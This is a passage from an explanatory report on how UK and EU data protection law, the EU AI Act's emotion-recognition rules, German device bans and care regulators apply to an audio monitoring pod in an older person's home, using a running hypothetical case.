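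The County Court's *Fairhurst v Woodard* describes Jon Woodard's Ring doorbell and a camera on his shed that pointed at a car park, both of which recorded sound as well as video. His neighbour Mary Fairhurst sued, and in October 2021 the court upheld her claims for harassment and breach of data protection law but rejected her claim in nuisance, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *UK homeowner's use of Ring security camera found to infringe UK GDPR*. Woodard argued that he was preventing crime. HNK Solicitors explain that the judge considered the audio particularly problematic because the devices picked up sound from further away than they could film. People could therefore be recorded without knowing the device was there.

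A county court ruling doesn't bind other courts, and neither case involved a microphone inside a home. Still, Joan's daughter could lose the exemption if the recorder picked up the neighbours' arguments through a thin wall, because that speech would have nothing to do with Joan's safety. She would also have trouble claiming it if she employed a care worker directly and used the recordings to check on them, because she would be acting as an employer.

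The exemption doesn't cover the agency or its supplier. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, takes the same view of companies that make smart products, according to Browne Jacobson's *Retailers, ICO and data protection compliance*. Joan's friend could therefore have data protection rights against the agency and the supplier but not against the daughter, even if all three have the same clip.

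### Who controls the data

A controller decides whether to collect data, about whom, for what purpose and for how long. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions, though it may choose technical details such as how to store the data. A company's actual decisions determine its role, whatever its contract says, as the ICO's *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?* explains. ("IoT", the Internet of Things, means everyday products that connect to the internet.)

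The agency is a controller because it chose to put the pod in Joan's home and uses the clips to look after her. The supplier is a processor while it detects events and sends alerts on the agency's behalf. If it also uses the clips to improve its own software, it becomes a controller for that purpose. If it chooses the triggers and the storage period, it may be a joint controller with the agency.

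Sensi's contract makes the agency "solely responsible" for obtaining consent. Under British or EU law, such a clause could determine which company pays for a mistake, but it couldn't turn a controller into a processor.

The ICO finalised its guidance on consumer smart products in June 2026, as it announced in *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026). The guidance covers smart speakers but not equipment used in enterprise settings, so a pod supplied by an agency may fall outside it. The UK GDPR applies either way, and the guidance is a good indication of how the ICO would interpret it.

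### A legal basis for each person

A controller needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. The ICO's *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?* identifies consent, contract, legal obligation and legitimate interests as the most relevant to smart products.

The ICO says that consent is the wrong legal basis for processing someone's data if the organisation would carry on under a different basis after that person refused. If an agency intends to leave the pod on whatever Joan says, because it is worried about falls, it should not ask for her consent as though refusing would stop the recording.

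Contract may be a better legal basis. The ICO gives the example of a GPS tracker that a parent buys for an eight-year-old. The tracker can't work without the child's location, so the ICO recommends relying on a contract instead of consent. A listening device can't work without sound, so the same reasoning could apply to Joan. However, the regulation limits this basis to a contract with the person whose data the controller uses, and the ICO doesn't explain how a parent's purchase meets that condition. Contract therefore fits Joan's case if she signed up for the service herself, but much less well if her daughter did.

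Joan's friend has no contract with the agency, and she hasn't consented by sitting down in the living room. The ICO says that silence, default settings and general terms and conditions don't count as valid consent. Sensi's sample wording, in which the user consents on visitors' behalf, would therefore not be valid consent in Britain.

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. The agency would have to show that it has a genuine purpose, that the recording is necessary for that purpose, and that the friend's interests don't outweigh it. A clip of Joan crying for help would probably meet this test, even with the friend's voice in the background. A clip saved because the friend mentioned her hospital appointment probably wouldn't, since the agency doesn't need to know about the appointment. The friend could also object, and the agency would then have to stop using her data unless it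 had compelling grounds to continue.

The agency would probably rely on legitimate interests for its care workers too, because they can rarely refuse an employer freely.

A second set of rules protects information on the device. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats a voice assistant as "terminal equipment" under the e-Privacy Directive, according to Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants*. Storing information on such a device or retrieving it generally requires consent, and British rules are similar. The main exception is for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested. If Joan asked for monitoring, the exception should cover alerting the agency to a possible fall, but it would not cover sending clips to train the supplier's next model.

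### Health data and voiceprints

The GDPR treats health data, and biometric data used to identify someone, as special categories of data. To use them, a controller needs a legal basis and must also meet one of ten further conditions.

Ordinary data can become health data depending on how a company uses it. In its June 2025 *Draft guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services*, the ICO says a step count is unlikely to be health data on its own, but probably is if an insurer uses it to predict a customer's health. Similarly, the sound of a toilet flushing becomes health data when software counts the flushes to look for signs of a urinary infection. The ICO also treats deliberate guesses about health as health data, so a depression score would count even if it were wrong.

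Two conditions could cover Joan's health data. She could give explicit consent in a clear spoken or written statement, or the agency could rely on the condition for providing health or social care, if the people handling the data have a duty of confidentiality. Neither condition fits her friend, who isn't a client and has told the agency nothing. The supplier could argue that it never meant to collect the friend's health data. That defence is fair if the friend mentions her diagnosis while Joan is lying on the floor, but poor if the supplier has put hospital visits on its list of triggers.

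The draft guidance is equally strict about voiceprints. The ICO concluded that even an unregistered person's speech is special category data if a smart speaker compares it with stored voice IDs, because the comparison is partly meant to identify who is talking. Bloom Stebbins made a similar argument against Amazon in Illinois. The ICO's *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services* reports that one of its 13 respondents disagreed about when a voice ID is special category data, and that the final guidance explains this in more detail.

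The EDPB's draft guidelines also treated a voiceprint used for identification as special category data, as Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants* explains. The draft normally required freely given consent, which meant offering an equivalent service without a voiceprint. It also called for storing voiceprints on the user's device. The Board adopted the final version, *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), that July. It distinguishes registered users, non-registered users such as family members, and accidental users, whose speech the device records without their knowledge. Joan's friend most resembles an accidental user.

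An equivalent service for Joan would have to detect falls and cries without checking whose voice it heard. That is technically possible, but the agency would be less able to tell which remarks were hers.

The ICO also illustrates a notice in a smart speaker's app that tells people the speaker has detected a new voice and asks whether to set up another voice ID. With Joan's pod, that notice would probably reach her daughter rather than the friend. A spoken request, which the ICO also illustrates, would at least reach the friend.

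### Assessments, storage and requests from visitors

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any high-risk use of personal data. The assessment sets out the risks to people and how the controller will reduce them. The ICO expects one for most smart products, because they reveal a household's habits, health and relationships.

The ICO asks designers whether they could achieve their purpose less intrusively. Joan's agency would therefore need to explain why radar wouldn't be enough. It could say that radar can't detect someone calling for help from bed. This is a good reason to save calls for help, but not conversations about sleep.

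The GDPR sets no fixed maximum storage period. A controller may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and must tell people either how long it will keep the data or how it will decide. Sensi's contract states no period for audio, so a British agency using similar terms would have to set one.

Joan's friend can ask the agency for a copy of her own data without having an account. The agency normally has a month to reply and can't charge her. But the ICO acknowledges that people without accounts may struggle to get information or use their rights.

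If the agency can show that it can't identify her in its recordings, it doesn't have to collect more data to answer her request. She can help it find them by giving the date and time of her visit instead of a voice sample, as she can under Washington's law. The clip also contains Joan's words, so the agency may have to remove them or ask Joan before it sends a copy.

The friend can ask for deletion if the agency recorded her unlawfully, or if she objects and the agency has no overriding reason to keep the clip. The agency must then pass her request on to anyone it sent the clip to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The household exemption may still allow Joan's daughter to keep her copy.

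### What the EU AI Act says about emotion

The EU's AI Act adds rules for software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice. It doesn't apply in Britain, where mood scores fall under the general data protection rules.

The act's preamble lists emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger, but excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. Software that detects a raised voice isn't recognising emotion unless it uses the raised voice to infer one. A pod could report "shouting, living room" without falling under these rules, but not "angry, living room". Software that judges mood only from a transcript probably also falls outside the rules. Sensi says its model doesn't rely on particular words, so its sentiment labels would be harder to exclude from them.

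Three rules in the EU's AI Act could apply to a care monitor. The first bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The second classifies other emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties to manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight and declare the system's accuracy. The third requires an organisation that uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, no later than their first exposure.

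If Joan and her friend lived in France, the duty to inform would cover them both, but it would not give the friend a right to refuse. It also would not apply to a daughter who used a mood-scoring app privately to look after her mother, since the act exempts purely personal use from users' duties.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards. It did not postpone the ban on emotion recognition at work or the duty to inform people, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms.

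| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since 2 February 2025; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

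The delay may last longer for some monitors. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the rules generally apply to it only after a significant change to its design. A mood monitor that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties until its maker made such a change.

The postponement matters for Joan because the rules would require the maker to declare the system's accuracy and use suitably representative data. Few collections of emotional speech include anyone over 65, so the data requirement would take work to meet. Until the rules apply, she may learn that software is scoring her mood but not how often it is wrong.

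### Whether a client's home is a workplace

If Joan's living room is a workplace, the ban could stop her agency from scoring a care worker's mood there. A business that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

One argument for treating the home as a workplace is that the care worker does her job there and may have no other place of work. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's bans define a workplace broadly, as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for their employer, including temporary and mobile sites. The reason for the ban also applies in a home. The act's preamble refers to the imbalance of power at work, and a care worker has no more power over her employer in a client's house than she would in an office.

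On the other side, Joan's living room is in a private home, and the agency installed the pod to look after her. If a worker's presence turned the room into a workplace for everyone in it, monitoring Joan's mood might become illegal whenever a care worker or plumber arrived and legal again when they left. Parliament and the member states could have mentioned private homes if they had wanted that result.

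These objections show that the ban shouldn't protect everyone in the room in the same way, but they don't rule out protecting the worker. The more sensible reading is that Joan's home is a workplace for the care worker but not for Joan. The agency could then score Joan's mood, subject to the other rules, but not the worker's. The Commission's guidelines take a similar approach to call centres, where a company may analyse its customers' emotions but not its staff's. The guidelines aren't binding, and the courts have the final say.

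Separating the two voices is difficult. A pod that scores every voice would score the worker's too, even if the agency never looked at the result. To exclude her, the software would have to recognise her, which means making a voiceprint, and Potamitis's system often attributed speech to the wrong person. Turning off mood scoring during her visits would be simpler, and the pod could still detect falls and cries for help.

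The agency might claim the safety exception by arguing that an angry voice could be an early sign of abuse. The Commission's guidelines accept protecting life and health as a safety reason, but not protecting property, so the agency couldn't use the exception to look for thieves. The abuse argument is also weak if the software mistakes loudness for anger. Using mood scores to reward workers or match them with clients isn't a safety purpose.

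Software that evaluates workers' behaviour, or allocates work based on it, is also high-risk under a separate part of the act, even if it doesn't infer emotions. The duties for this software have been postponed to December 2027 as well.

### Microphones disguised as something else

Some countries restrict the device itself. Germany bans possessing, making and selling transmitting devices that look like another object or are hidden in an everyday one, and that are particularly suited to and intended for listening to people unnoticed.

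In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency applied an earlier version of this rule to My Friend Cayla, a talking doll. Cayla contained a microphone and sent children's questions over the internet through a phone app. Its Bluetooth connection was unprotected, so a stranger nearby could connect to the doll and listen or talk to the child. The agency took Cayla off the market and told parents to destroy the dolls, but said it didn't plan to take action against the parents.

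That November the agency also banned children's watches that let a parent call a number and listen in silently. It had found that some parents used the watches to listen to teachers in class. The same objection could apply to a pendant that let a relative secretly listen to an older person's care worker.

A plain white pod in a wall socket is harder to classify. It doesn't look like a toy or a pen, and an agency that explains it to the household isn't trying to hide it, but a visitor could mistake it for an air freshener. A maker could reduce the legal risk by printing a microphone symbol on the front and adding a light or sound that shows when the pod is recording. A camera hidden in a pen, like the ones the New York nanny described, would be much more clearly illegal in Germany.

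Legally owning a device doesn't give someone the right to record with it. Under a separate German law, anyone who records another person's private speech without authority faces up to three years in prison.

### Care regulators and enforcement

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care providers in England, allows surveillance but expects providers to have a legitimate purpose, consider less intrusive options, consult the people affected and assess the effect on their privacy. It expects covert surveillance to be exceptional. Its guidance on dignity also says that surveillance must be in the best interests of the people using the service, which makes it hard for an agency to justify a pod mainly as a way to manage staff.

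The CQC has separate advice for families who are thinking about recording care themselves. It encourages them to consider raising their concerns in other ways first, and to consider the privacy of the person receiving care and of anyone else the device might record. The CQC regulates care only in England, so agencies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have other regulators.

European authorities have acted against home audio products, though the examples below involve toys and a voice assistant. In December 2017 the French data protection authority, CNIL, gave the maker of the Cayla doll formal notice to fix the doll and a toy robot. Its inspectors had found that someone nine metres away, outside the building, could connect a phone to the toys without a password and hear conversations around them.

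In August 2019, after Google Assistant recordings were leaked to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, Hamburg's data protection authority began proceedings to stop Google's staff and contractors from listening to such recordings. Ireland was responsible for supervising Google in the EU, so Hamburg used an emergency power to act for up to three months. Google agreed to pause human review across the EU for at least that long. The Assistant could still make recordings by mistake during the pause.
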